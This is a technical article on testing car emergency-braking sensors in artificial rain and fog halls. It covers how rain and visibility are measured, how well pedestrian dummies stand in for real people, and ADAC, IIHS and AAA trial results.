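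A disdrometer measures individual drops as they fall through a sheet of laser light. It calculates each drop's diameter from how much the light dims and its speed from how long the dimming lasts. Adding up the drops' volumes gives the rain's intensity, but volume depends on the cube of diameter, so a drop measured 10 per cent too wide adds 33 per cent too much water. *Rain Validation* calls ROADVIEW's disdrometer unsuitable for measuring intensity in artificial rain, which is why the testers also collected water.

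Calibrating a disdrometer is difficult too. Laboratories drop metal spheres of known size through the beam, but *Laser disdrometer calibration* (Montopoli, Adirosi and colleagues) cites recent research in which water drops gave different size readings from metal spheres. SIST's *Hydrometry* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a European standard, uses laboratory performance to classify rain gauges that do not collect water. It does not cover performance in the field, so a good rating does not guarantee a correct reading under a row of nozzles.

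A visibility meter sends out light and measures how nearby fog droplets scatter it. In CARISSMA's hall, the readings fluctuated as fog touched the cold floor and walls and moved in layers. Fadl and colleagues therefore recommend using images from at least 30 consecutive seconds and matching them to the average visibility over that time. This works for a parked car, although visibility changes by about 13 per cent in 30 seconds if it rises from 8 to 100 metres in ten minutes at a constant percentage rate. A moving car crosses the whole hall in only a few seconds, so several visibility meters along its path would describe its fog better than a longer average at one point.

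### How far the rain differs from the setting

Xia and colleagues cite measurements that ROADVIEW made on CARISSMA's outdoor track and at PAVIN. The last column is calculated from the rounded values in the other two.

| Facility | Setting | Measured mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor track | 10 mm/h | 8.7 mm/h | −13% |
| CARISSMA, outdoor track | 25 mm/h | 17.4 mm/h | −30% |
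| CARISSMA, outdoor track | 50 mm/h | 31.2 mm/h | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 mm/h | 19 mm/h | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 mm/h | 39 mm/h | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 mm/h | 83 mm/h | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 mm/h | 139 mm/h | −21% |

Xia and colleagues put the deviation at PAVIN at 12 to 26 per cent, slightly more than these values give, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion. At a setting of 50, a car in PAVIN is exposed to a quarter more rain than a car on CARISSMA's track, and the actual intensity differs from 50 at both sites.

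PAVIN calculates its intensity by dividing the water flow at the pump by the area on which the rain falls. The result includes any water that hits the walls or drifts away as mist, which may explain the shortfall at the higher settings, though not the excess at the lowest. At CARISSMA, wind is an obvious possible cause. In *REHEARSE-3D*, a dataset recorded on the same track, Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025) mapped the rain at the 10 mm/h setting. They found 8 to 14 mm/h over the first 80 metres but less than 2 mm/h beyond, and attributed the unevenness to wind.

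Raisuddin and colleagues nevertheless state that the average intensities match the settings, which seems to contradict the ROADVIEW figures. Both can be true at the lowest setting. If the rain averages 11 mm/h over the first 80 metres and 1 mm/h over the remaining 32, the average is close to the setting in the first part but only about 8 mm/h over the whole length. This would not explain the much larger shortfalls at the 25 and 50 mm/h settings.

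The shrinking length of the rain also makes the settings harder to compare. How much light the rain removes depends on both its intensity and the distance the light travels through it. Multiplying ROADVIEW's measured intensity by the length of the rain gives 974 for the settings of 10 and 25, and 874 for 50. With drops of the same size, a target at the far end of the rain would therefore be about equally hard to see at all three settings. To compare intensities, testers need to keep the target at the same distance, within the 28 metres that the rain covers at every setting.

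### Why the same intensity can hide different drops

Rainfall intensity measures the volume of water that reaches the ground, but how much the rain weakens light depends on the combined cross-section of the drops in the air. A given volume of water has a larger combined cross-section when it is divided into smaller drops. Small drops also fall more slowly, so more of them are in the air at once.

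For drops of a single diameter D falling at speed v, the number in each cubic metre is the intensity R divided by the volume of one drop and by v. A drop removes about twice the light that strikes it, because it also bends light passing its edge. Multiplying the number of drops by twice their cross-section gives the extinction coefficient:

β = 3R/(D·v).

The table gives this formula's results for a rainfall of 50 mm/h, using natural fall speeds. The last column shows how much lidar light remains after travelling to a target 20 metres away and back.

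| Drop diameter | Fall speed | Drops per cubic metre | Lidar light left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 2.1 m/s | about 100,000 | 20% |
| 1 mm | 4.0 m/s | about 6,600 | 66% |
| 2 mm | 6.5 m/s | about 510 | 88% |
| 4 mm | 8.8 m/s | about 47 | 95% |

Real rain contains a mixture of drop sizes, and some of the light that drops bend only slightly still reaches the sensor, so actual losses may be smaller. But a hall that produces 50 mm/h as a fine spray could make a lidar miss targets it would easily detect in a natural downpour of the same intensity. Radar may have the opposite bias, because drops well under a millimetre return much weaker echoes than the same amount of water in larger drops.

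The formula also shows how lidar returns could recover in heavier rain. In the trial mentioned earlier, from *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars*, Montalban, Reymann and colleagues (2021) recorded a static scene at 20 to 120 mm/h, and target points partly recovered at the highest setting. If going from 80 to 120 mm/h increased the typical drop from 1 to 1.5 millimetres (invented sizes), the intensity would rise by half but D·v would double, so β would fall by about a quarter. The change of nozzles makes this explanation plausible. The experimenters also estimated the intensity from the water flow instead of measuring it, so less rain than the setting implied may have crossed the laser beams.

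A raindrop must fall some distance to reach its natural speed. Assuming air resistance proportional to the square of speed, a 2-millimetre drop starting from rest reaches about 80 per cent of that speed after falling 2.2 metres, the height of PAVIN, and a 4-millimetre drop reaches about 65 per cent. Nozzles that spray downwards can make up some of the difference. Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Weather Characterization* (2025) reports slow drops even from a height of 10 metres, on a road where researchers measured the rain with a disdrometer mounted on a vehicle. The institute attributes this to the limited height, but by the same calculation drops of both sizes should reach at least 95 per cent of their natural speed from there. Something else probably contributed, perhaps wind, which the researchers found affected the disdrometer's accuracy. They also found that kinked hoses changed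 the flow, and that setting the rain towers by pressure gave more consistent rain than judging it by eye.

### Matching artificial rain to real rain

Xia and colleagues, most of them at Tongji University in Shanghai, developed a method for matching the artificial rain along a particular path to the real rain it most resembles. They began with a reference library of more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, with intensities up to 20 mm/h, which a disdrometer recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China. Each sample is a 32-by-32 grid of diameter and speed classes, with the number of drops in each cell.

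They then mapped the rain in a test facility set to drizzle. They measured it at 45 points under a group of three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. The points formed five lengthwise rows of nine, which became Paths I to V. They later added Path VI between Paths IV and V, interpolating its values from those two.

At each point, they compare the artificial drops with natural rain whose intensity is within 10 per cent or 0.1 mm/h, whichever is larger. They average the closest library samples and compare the resulting grid with the artificial one using structural similarity, a measure better known for comparing images. The point's realism score is this similarity score, lowered if the artificial rain has drops in cells where the natural rain has none, or if the counts in a cell differ greatly.

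The equivalent rainfall of a path is the average intensity of its points, weighted by their realism:

R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the intensity at point i and wᵢ its realism score. Suppose one point has 8 mm/h and a score of 0.6, and another has 14 mm/h and a score of 0.2 (again invented). Their plain average is 11 mm/h, but their equivalent rainfall is 9.5. The spread of intensities around this value gives a basic uncertainty, which Xia and colleagues increase if the path's realism is below a chosen threshold. They then compare every point again, this time with natural rain at the equivalent intensity, and average the scores to obtain the realism of the path.

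The last step corrects for the lidar's response. Xia and colleagues placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and recorded the number of points on it and their average reflectivity. *RainSense* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the same measurements in natural rain, using the same lidar model and a dummy at the same distance. If a result in artificial rain falls outside the range measured in natural rain of the equivalent intensity, the uncertainty grows in proportion to how far outside it falls.

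| Path | Plain average | Equivalent rainfall | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 mm/h | 8.40 ± 0.95 mm/h | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 mm/h | 13.19 ± 1.75 mm/h | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 mm/h | 13.03 ± 1.55 mm/h | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 mm/h | 11.54 ± 0.31 mm/h | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 mm/h | 5.48 ± 0.87 mm/h | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 mm/h | 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h | 0.46 |

A single setting produced average intensities from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h within the width of a lane. Xia and colleagues prefer Paths IV and VI, which have the smallest uncertainties and lidar results closest to those in natural rain. Path V has more realistic drops, but the lidar recorded too many points on the dummy there. Paths II and III have the heaviest rain and the least realistic drops.

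A path whose drops matched natural rain exactly would score 1, so 0.43 and 0.46 indicate only a partial resemblance. The scores also depend on weights that Xia and colleagues chose, and nobody has shown how the scores relate to a miss rate. Testers can use them to choose between paths in one hall, but they cannot conclude from a score of 0.46 that a car would miss as many pedestrians on that path as in natural rain at 8.28 mm/h.

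The stated uncertainties look too small, probably because the calculation treats interpolated points as additional measurements. The nine measured intensities on Path IV have a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. If they were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.6 mm/h, twice the final value of 0.31 in the table. Path VI consists entirely of interpolated values, and averaging two paths smooths out some of their variation, so the rain on Path VI may look steadier than it is. The intensities also come from a disdrometer, a type of instrument that ROADVIEW's testers did not trust to measure intensity in artificial rain.

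The method's greatest practical limit is the range of rain rates it covers. The library and *RainSense* both stop at 20 mm/h, so testers can't use them to judge Jtown's lowest setting of 30 mm/h, let alone the 100 mm/h used in many trials. They would first need to record heavier natural rain, and even a minute of rain that heavy is rare in most places.

### Weather effects that halls usually leave out

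In many trials the car stands still, and the sensors may stay dry. Hasirlioglu and Riener (2019), in *Challenges in Object Detection Under Rainy Weather Conditions*, put their sensors in front of the artificial rain because some were not waterproof. A moving car drives into the drops. At 100 km/h, in rain of 10 mm/h with 2-millimetre drops, an upright surface facing forwards would receive as much water as level ground does in rain of 43 mm/h, if the airflow did not deflect any drops. The same surface on a parked car in still air would receive almost none. A trial with a parked car therefore probably underestimates the miss rate, although fast air can also blow water off a lens, so the bias could be smaller than the amount of water suggests.

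Dirt has a more predictable effect. Testers usually start with clean sensors, whereas mud and road salt build up on a car in use. The miss rate measured in the hall will then be lower than on the road, especially for cars without a sensor-cleaning system.

The spray behind a lorry can be much denser than the rain around it, and it hangs at about the height of a car's sensors. It continues after the rain has stopped, as long as the road is wet. Tests in a hall without other moving vehicles leave out this spray, so they underestimate the miss rate, most of all for motorway driving.

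Fadl and colleagues list the lack of wind as a difference between their hall and real weather. Wind drives rain against the sensors even when the car is stationary, so leaving it out makes the test easier. In fog, wind may either open a gap that lets the sensors detect a pedestrian early or carry a thicker patch into the line of sight just when the car must act.

Because halls are short, testers often measure detection at 10 or 20 metres, which underestimates the miss rate for a car at motorway speed. The wall behind the dummy also biases the result, because a wall a few metres back stays visible, whereas a distant background in real fog fades to an even grey. A dark coat may therefore stand out against a pale wall or be hidden by a dark one.

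A few lamps under a roof usually create less airlight in fog than the open sky does, so tests in the hall may underestimate how often obstacles are missed in daytime. A low sun shining through fog or off a wet road is even harder for a camera, and Jtown's artificial sunlight can reproduce some of these effects. The positions of headlamps and street lights matter more at night, when the sky contributes less light.

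Halls can also make detection harder than it is on the road, because they produce too many fine drops and their smooth floors reflect well when wet. At 100 mm/h, Hasirlioglu and Riener's lidar recorded a mirror image of the target car below the floor, and their software merged the car and its reflection into one object about twice as large. The software also detected two false objects between the lidar and the car. A wet road can produce such reflections too, but a flat hall floor may exaggerate them. These opposing biases need not cancel out, and their net effect may differ between cars, so testers cannot apply one fixed correction to a hall's miss rate.

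### The weather record a trial should publish

Readers need enough information to reconstruct the weather between the sensors and the target in each run. At a minimum, the record should contain:

- The setting and the measured rainfall intensity or visibility for each run, with the times of measurement and the averaging period.
- The length of the rain or fog, the position of the target, and a map of how the intensity or visibility varied along the line of sight.
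- The drop-size distribution and, for rain, the fall speeds at each setting.
- The nozzle type, water pressure and height of the nozzles, including any change between settings.
- The model, position and last calibration of each instrument, and the contrast threshold used to define visibility.
- Wind, temperature, humidity, light level and the positions of lamps.
- Whether the road, target and sensors were wet or dirty, and when anyone cleaned them or used the wipers.
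- The limits for a valid run and the result of every run discarded because of the weather.

Collecting water for thirty minutes takes too long to repeat for each run. Testers can instead map the rain before and after the trial, using containers to measure its intensity and a disdrometer to measure the drops, and leave one instrument running at a fixed point throughout. In fog, they can do the same with visibility meters. If the before and after maps differ by more than the gap between two neighbouring settings, the trial can't show how the miss rate changes from one setting to the other.

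## Choosing dummies and checking that they stand in for people and vehicles

A trial with a dummy measures how often the car misses the dummy, however well testers have measured the weather. To treat the result as a miss rate for people, they need evidence that the car's sensors and software respond to the dummy much as they would to a person.

### What a dummy must reproduce for each sensor

A camera detector works from a person's outline, posture, movement and contrast with the background. *Evaluation of Pedestrian Targets*, by Lemmen, Stoll and colleagues, describes how European carmakers, suppliers and test houses agreed on these features before the pedestrian tests that Euro NCAP planned for 2016. Their adult dummy is 1.80 metres tall and 0.50 metres across the shoulders, and leans forward by about 5 degrees, as people do when they walk. One of the projects involved also wanted the brightness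 of the clothing to differ from that of the background by at least 50 per cent.

That minimum contrast makes a fog trial easier than many real encounters. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a quarter of the contrast remains at 23 metres, so a dummy that starts with 50 per cent contrast has about 13 per cent left. A person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge might start with 10 per cent and have 2.5 per cent left.

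For lidar tests, the dummy's clothing has to reflect the right amount of near-infrared light. Nobody can judge this by eye, because many black dyes let these wavelengths through, and a black cotton coat may reflect nearly as much as a pale one. For infrared sensors, Lemmen and colleagues specify a reflectivity of 40 to 60 per cent at 850 nanometres, fairly close to the 905 nanometres that many car lidars use. Such a dummy represents a person in ordinary clothes, and tests with it provide little evidence about how well lidar detects someone whose coat reflects 10 per cent.

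The strength of a radar echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, the apparent area with which it reflects radio waves. A small metal reflector could match a person's total cross-section, but Lemmen and colleagues reject it because all of the echo would come from one spot, whereas a person reflects from the whole body. Errors in the total have a limited effect on detection range, which grows with the fourth root of the cross-section, so a dummy with twice a person's cross-section is detectable about 19 per cent farther away.

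Moving limbs also change the frequency of the radar echo, an effect known as micro-Doppler. A body part moving towards the radar at speed v shifts the frequency by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 77 gigahertz, that is about 510 hertz for each metre per second. If a pedestrian 23 metres ahead and 5 metres to one side walks towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s, only about a fifth of that motion is directed at the car, so the torso adds about 150 hertz to the shift caused by the car's own speed. A foot swinging forward at 4 m/s adds about 440 hertz, and a foot on the ground adds none. A dummy with rigid legs would add only the 150 hertz, and radar software that relies on the wider spread might not class it as a person.

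A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off. An unheated dummy soon reaches air temperature and can almost disappear from the image, so a car that relies on thermal imaging would do worse in the trial than on the road. 4activeSystems' *4activePA* (2024), the data sheet for a pedestrian dummy, lists a heated version as an option.

### What the specifications leave open

The International Organization for Standardization sets requirements for test targets in its ISO 19206 series. Part 2 (ISO, 2018) covers two pedestrians, an adult man of average size walking and a child of six or seven running, and has requirements for optical, radar and thermal properties and for leg movement. Part 4 (ISO, 2020) covers cyclists and adds the frequency shifts from turning wheels and pedalling. For cars, Euro NCAP has its own specification of the Global Vehicle Target, a soft imitation car that should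 resemble a real one from almost any horizontal direction. Laboratories verify the target at the start of each series of official tests.

Manufacturers follow these documents when they build pedestrian dummies. Messring's *Euro NCAP Pedestrian Targets* (2024) describes an adult dummy with moving legs that walks at 3, 5 or 8 km/h and has magnets that let testers reassemble it after a crash. The ISO standard requires that a collision at 60 km/h cause no more than cosmetic damage to the car. A trial at 100 km/h therefore needs a way to pull the dummy aside or steer round it, so it can measure detection distance but not the outcome of a collision.

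Two of the omissions matter for trials in bad weather. ISO's clause on environmental conditions covers temperature, from −5 to 40 °C, but not water. The two body sizes also don't represent much of what people do in the rain, such as bending forward under a hood or carrying an umbrella that hides the head and shoulders.

The early evidence for the specifications also has a gap. Lemmen and colleagues report an event at which 16 vehicles approached a range of dummies, and the organisers judged that all the vehicles were best at detecting the dummies that met the draft requirements. But the dummy that a car detects best may be easier to detect than a person. Later radar work addressed this more directly. A European laboratory scanned volunteers as well as dummies, in several postures, and studied the influence of clothing, phones and jewellery. That work supports a comparison of radar signals,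 but it does not show that the software on a car built a decade later would recognise both people and dummies.

### Why a learned detector may treat a dummy differently

Developers train a learned detector on recordings of real traffic, and nobody specifies which features it uses to recognise a person. It may rely on faces, hair or folds in cloth that a dummy lacks. If so, a dummy that matches a person in size, contrast and radar cross-section can still receive a lower confidence score, and the trial will then overstate the miss rate for people.

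The opposite error is possible if the training data included dummies. The ISO standard says developers may use its targets for system development, and carmakers have a strong reason to do so because safety ratings depend on tests with the same few models. A detector trained on thousands of test-track recordings could learn to recognise the standard dummy by its blank face, its usual clothes or the platform beneath it. It would then detect the dummy more reliably than it detects a person, and the trial would understate the miss rate. Carmakers rarely disclose what their training data contains, so outsiders have to look for this effect in the detector's behaviour.

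Because of this problem, Perez and colleagues left one of Euro NCAP's robustness layers, variation in the target's type and appearance, out of their track study. They argue that developers train sensor software on real pedestrians, cyclists and cars, so nobody could guarantee that it would still classify an altered dummy as a real target. A failure might then reflect the alteration more than the car's ability to cope with an unusual pedestrian.

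Their argument also applies to the unaltered dummy. Its reflectivity and visibility meet the specification, but that does not guarantee that a car's software will classify it as a person. Testers do know that many cars brake for it in official tests, perhaps because manufacturers worked on the software until the cars did, which nobody has done for a dummy in a wet raincoat.

### Reflective clothing on dummies

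In October 2026, ADAC published a trial that deliberately varied the dummies' appearance. It tested six cars in the dark: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. For each car and scenario, the testers first found the highest speed at which the car avoided a dummy without warning clothing. They then repeated the test at that speed with the dummy in other clothes.

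All six cars avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the adult wore standard workwear of the type used by road workers, police and rescue services, nearly all detected it far too late or not at all. All six detected a child in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when the child wore reflective clothing and a school satchel. Only the Mercedes detected that child as it ran out from behind a parked car. According to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, an Austrian newspaper report, even the Mercedes warned too late or braked too little to prevent a collision with the adult in workwear.

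Because the testers chose each car's highest successful speed, the cars had almost no margin. With the braking assumed earlier, a car that just stops for the dummy from 50 km/h would hit it at 21 km/h if detection came only 0.2 seconds later. The test is therefore good at revealing whether clothing has an effect, but it measures the size of that effect poorly. ADAC warns against comparing the cars, since each had its own speed. Its announcement gives neither the speeds nor the number of runs.

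A car's highest successful speed can also be a lucky result that it would not repeat. For the adult dummy, the vest runs are evidence against this, because all six cars succeeded again. If the vest made no difference and each car had only a 60 per cent chance of repeating its success, all six would have succeeded in one run each only 5 per cent of the time. The child runs have no such check. The child dummy was also given different clothing and a satchel at the same time, so the satchel's effect on its outline may account for some of the failures.

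Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, describe a similar trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that insurers fund. They drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, and set the lighting at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. The Subaru's 2 per cent was a single run, which implies about 50 runs per car, or roughly four for each combination of clothing and light.

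The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams for the two cars that often failed, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car | Light on the crossing | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
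| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

With the strips, neither car slowed in what must have been about a dozen runs each. The strips clearly made the Mazda's performance worse, since it slowed for the same black clothes without them. On the unlit crossing, the Honda did not slow for any clothing with its low beams on, so those runs cannot show an effect of the strips. ADAC avoided this problem by starting from a speed at which each car succeeded, but IIHS's fixed speed lets readers compare the three cars. With so few runs, smaller differences in the table, such as the Honda's better result for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, may be due to chance.

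Across the trials, reflective material on the upper body did less harm than reflective strips on the limbs, although the Honda did not slow for the jacket either. The trials do not show why the strips do more harm. An ADAC spokesman quoted in dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, a news agency report, said the club's experts suspected that strips close to the ground were the cause, while IIHS suspects the strips' movement. Testing a dummy with strips on its lower legs, once with the legs moving and once with them locked, would help separate the two explanations.

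In the American Automobile Association's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), testers drove four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 40 km/h towards a dummy in high-visibility clothing of the highest American class. By day the clothing did no harm, and the cars avoided 95 per cent of collisions. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The clothing's colour and cut are the same by day and night, so a likely cause is headlamp light reflected by the strips, which can overexpose parts of the picture and leave the rest of the body dark.

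ADAC attributes the failures mainly to the classification software and expects that updates could fix many of them. This is plausible, because the Mercedes detected the reflective child and radar does not depend on headlamps. But overexposed strips also change what the camera records, so software may not be the only cause. Kidd and Spivey say the cause could be inadequate hardware or detection algorithms that are too brittle to handle variations in appearance.

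ADAC also concludes that these cars would be unable to detect a rescue worker on a dark road. That follows only if the clothing affects detection of a real worker as much as it affects detection of the dummy, and ADAC reported no recordings of real people in the same clothes. For example, a detector that lists objects scoring above 0.50 might give the plain dummy 0.65 and a person 0.90 (invented scores). If the strips lower both scores by 0.25, the detector misses the dummy but still detects the person. A detector that had learned the dummy from its training data might instead miss the person. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing because it makes them much easier for drivers to see.

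### Wet clothes and moving platforms

These clothing trials all tested reflective material without artificial rain or fog, and water may change its effect. Many reflective strips contain tiny glass beads that focus light onto a mirror layer and send it back to its source. Water on exposed beads spoils the focus, so the strip returns much less light, while strips sealed under plastic keep more of their brightness. Strips that interfere with camera detection on a dry night may therefore do so less in heavy rain.

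Ordinary cloth darkens when wet because water between the fibres reduces the light they scatter back, and this changes its contrast with the background. A 905-nanometre lidar also loses some signal when the cloth is wet, and a 1,550-nanometre lidar may lose considerably more because water absorbs that wavelength strongly.

For radar, a dummy and a person may differ more when soaked than when dry. The human body is largely water and already reflects radio waves strongly. A dummy is made of foam and cloth, with reflective layers that give it a human radar cross-section. Water on top can weaken the layers' echo or add its own, and the net effect depends on the dummy's construction. 4activeSystems describes its dummy as weatherproof, which is a claim about durability and does not establish that the radar cross-section stays the same when wet. ADAC used this model in its rain and fog trial, according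 to 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*. Evaporation also cools wet clothes, so a heated dummy needs a temperature check during the trial.

Testers can limit these changes by soaking the dummy for a fixed time before the first run or by starting every run with dry clothes, but they should not mix the two methods.

The sensors can also pick up the device that moves the dummy. A low robotic platform under the dummy's feet can reflect radar or appear in the camera image as a dark slab. Belts and rails are less conspicuous, but a wet rail may shine in the headlamps. Radar-absorbing covers reduce unwanted echoes when dry, but may be less effective once they have soaked up water. A learned detector may use the platform as a cue if its training data contained many dummies on platforms.

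Testers can check whether the system is responding to the platform by running the platform without a dummy in the same rain or fog. If the car brakes or the detector reports a person, the system may have detected the platform rather than the dummy in some of the main trial's successes. Testers can also photograph a person standing behind an identical platform and check whether the confidence score changes.

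### Comparing the dummy with real people

The most direct check is to put a dummy and a person in the same weather and compare the car's response to each. For the person's safety, the car stays still, with its wheels blocked and its sensors running. The person and the dummy stand side by side in front of it, in the same clothes and pose. At 20 metres from the car, a 2-metre gap puts them nearly 6 degrees apart, which is enough for most detectors to detect them separately.

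Both targets move back in steps of one metre until the detector loses them. Each target's detection distance is the farthest step at which it appears in at least nine of ten successive object lists. Testers then swap the targets and repeat the measurement, because fog is uneven and a drop on the lens may hide one side. They should also record the confidence scores at each step, since these can differ between the targets while the detector still lists both. Scores are comparable only within the same detector and software version.

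Comparing dummies with people in clear air cannot replace comparing them in fog. By the lidar formula, a sensor that can just detect cloth reflecting 50 per cent of the light at 100 metres in clear air can detect cloth reflecting 10 per cent at only 45 metres. In fog with a visibility of 20 metres, if the sensor can detect the brighter cloth up to 15 metres away, it can still detect the darker cloth at more than 11 metres. Fog shrinks differences in range that come from reflectivity, but it could widen those that come from the software, for instance if a detector recognises people by fine detail and dummies by a bold outline.

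In an invented example, 12 people of different sizes each stand beside a dummy in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. Each person wears a different outfit, from a dark coat to a reflective jacket, and the dummy is dressed to match. Subtracting the person's detection distance from the dummy's gives 3, −1, 2, 4, 0, 1, 3, −2, 2, 1, 4 and 1 metres. On average, the detector finds the dummy from 1.5 metres farther away than the person.

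The differences have a standard deviation of 1.9 metres. Dividing it by the square root of 12 gives a standard error of 0.54, and multiplying that by 2.2, the factor for 12 pairs, gives a margin of 1.2 metres. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference is therefore 0.3 to 2.7 metres.

Suppose that in the main trial at 50 km/h, detection distances for the dummy are normally distributed with a mean of 27.5 metres and a standard deviation of 2.5 metres. If detection at less than the required 23 metres counts as a miss, the car misses the dummy in about 4 per cent of runs. If it detects people 1.5 metres closer than the dummy, with the same spread, it misses 12 per cent of them. At the two ends of the interval, the miss rate for people is 5 and 24 per cent. A difference of a metre or two between dummy and person can therefore matter more than the trial's statistical uncertainty.

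Before starting, testers should work out the smallest difference they are likely to detect. With the spread in this example, 12 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.7 metres, but would miss a difference of 1 metre more than half the time. Detecting a difference of half a metre would take more than 110 pairs. If the interval includes zero, testers should publish the end farther from zero as the largest difference the comparison leaves possible, rather than reporting only "no significant difference".

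When testers record only whether the detector finds each target at the required distance, matching results for a dummy and a person are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the results match in 40 out of 40 pairs, the detector could still miss up to 7 per cent of people while finding the dummy beside them, by the arithmetic used earlier for runs without a miss. That is above the 5 per cent limit that many testers would want their trials to support. Repeated recordings of the same person do not count as new pairs.

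The dummies should vary in size, clothing and pose as people do on wet streets, with some carrying umbrellas, wearing hoods or rucksacks, or facing away. To check leg movement, testers can have a person walk across the far end of the hall in front of the parked car, then send the dummy across on its carrier at the same speed. If the difference between person and dummy changes greatly from one outfit to another, a single average correction will be wrong for most people, so testers should report the outfits separately.

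An end-to-end driving system may not produce a list of detected objects that testers can use to compare a dummy with a person, and they can't compare braking while the car is parked. If the developer cooperates, testers can record a slow approach to the dummy and an approach that stops well short of the person, feed both recordings to the network, and compare the speeds it plans at the same distances. Without that access, they can compare only contrast, lidar points and radar echoes, so they won't know whether the software responds differently to the dummy and the person.

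Vehicle targets are easier to check, because a real car can stand beside the target in fog for as long as necessary. In rain, testers should repeat the comparison after the last run, when the target's panels have been wet for hours and may have been hit several times.

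## What published trials have found

In April 2026, ADAC tested the automatic emergency braking of six cars in artificial rain and fog, in a weather hall of about 1,600 square metres that the engineering company AVL runs in Roding, Bavaria. Each car drove at 30 km/h towards a standard adult pedestrian dummy crossing its path at 5 km/h and, in separate runs, towards a stationary vehicle target with its rear lights on. Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Assistenzsysteme im Regen und Nebel*, a German motoring news report, describes how the testers varied the fog and rain and, in one case, shone a lamp through the fog to imitate a low sun. They made three runs of each case, or two if both had the same outcome, according to Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?*, a Polish report that also gives the scores.

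| Car | Sensors | Score | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | Camera, radar | 92% | Stopped even in dense fog, but broke off braking once |
| Nio EL6 | Camera, radar, lidar | 88% | Little or no reaction with visibility under 20 m |
| Tesla Model Y | Cameras | 78% | Coped with rain and light fog, but only warned in harder cases |
| Subaru Impreza | Stereo camera | 77% | Announced poor visibility and switched the system off |
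| VW T-Roc | Camera, radar | 65% | Stopped working in dense fog |
| BYD Seal | Camera, radar | 38% | Almost no reaction in heavy rain or dense fog |

No car in ADAC's trial succeeded in every case, and in dense fog most failed to brake properly for either obstacle. Interia reports that ADAC ran the trial to check the manufacturers' data that Euro NCAP now relies on to account for bad weather.

The low speed made the task easier. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car at 30 km/h must detect an obstacle from about 10 metres. In fog with a visibility of 20 metres, 22 per cent of the camera contrast remains at that distance. At 50 km/h, the car must detect the obstacle from 23 metres, where only 3 per cent remains. The Mercedes's success in dense fog is therefore evidence of how it would perform on a street with a 30 km/h limit, but is little evidence of how it would perform on a country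 road.

The crossing dummy tests prediction as well as detection. When the car is 10 metres away, it would reach the dummy's line in 1.2 seconds. A dummy that will meet the middle of the bumper is then still 1.7 metres from the car's centre line, outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. The software must predict that the dummy will step in front of the car, because by the time the dummy does, the car has too little room to stop.

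The vehicle target's rear lights probably helped the cameras, because light from a lamp crosses the fog once, while headlamp light reflected from an unlit car crosses it twice. A car that stopped for this target might still hit a broken-down car without lights.

### What the percentages measure

Autoblog.nl's *Noodremassistent van BYD remt bijna helemaal nergens voor*, a Dutch report, treats the Tesla's 78 per cent as the share of situations in which the car intervened and prevented a collision. Auto-Medienportal reports that in harder cases the Tesla detected the obstacle or gave a warning but did not brake, so the other 22 per cent should not be read as the share of obstacles it missed. Origo's *Ködben, esőben szenvednek a gyalogosfelismerők* (2026), a Hungarian report, says the Tesla recognised the pedestrian in all conditions but several times did not react. If so, its detection rate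 was higher than its rate of avoided collisions.

The scores, 78 for the Tesla and 77 for the Subaru, are doubtful even as rates of avoided collisions. If each were the percentage of cases the car passed, with the same equally weighted cases for both cars, the results would be less than 2 points apart after allowing for rounding, which would require more than 50 cases. With two obstacles, that means more than 25 kinds of weather, far more than the reports suggest. ADAC more likely gave partial credit, weighted some cases more heavily, or counted individual runs, whose number could differ between cars.

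Cars with similar overall scores can perform very differently on the individual parts of a test. The Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC tested automatic braking while reversing, and weighted pedestrians at 50 per cent, stationary obstacles at 20 per cent and backing out of a parking space at 30 per cent. The BYD Seal scored 33, 25 and 100 per cent on the three parts, which gives 51.5 per cent overall. The Renault 5 scored 67, 75 and 0 per cent, which gives 48.5 per cent. ADAC may have used a different formula for its April scores, but any single percentage that combines rain, light fog and dense fog can hide similar differences.

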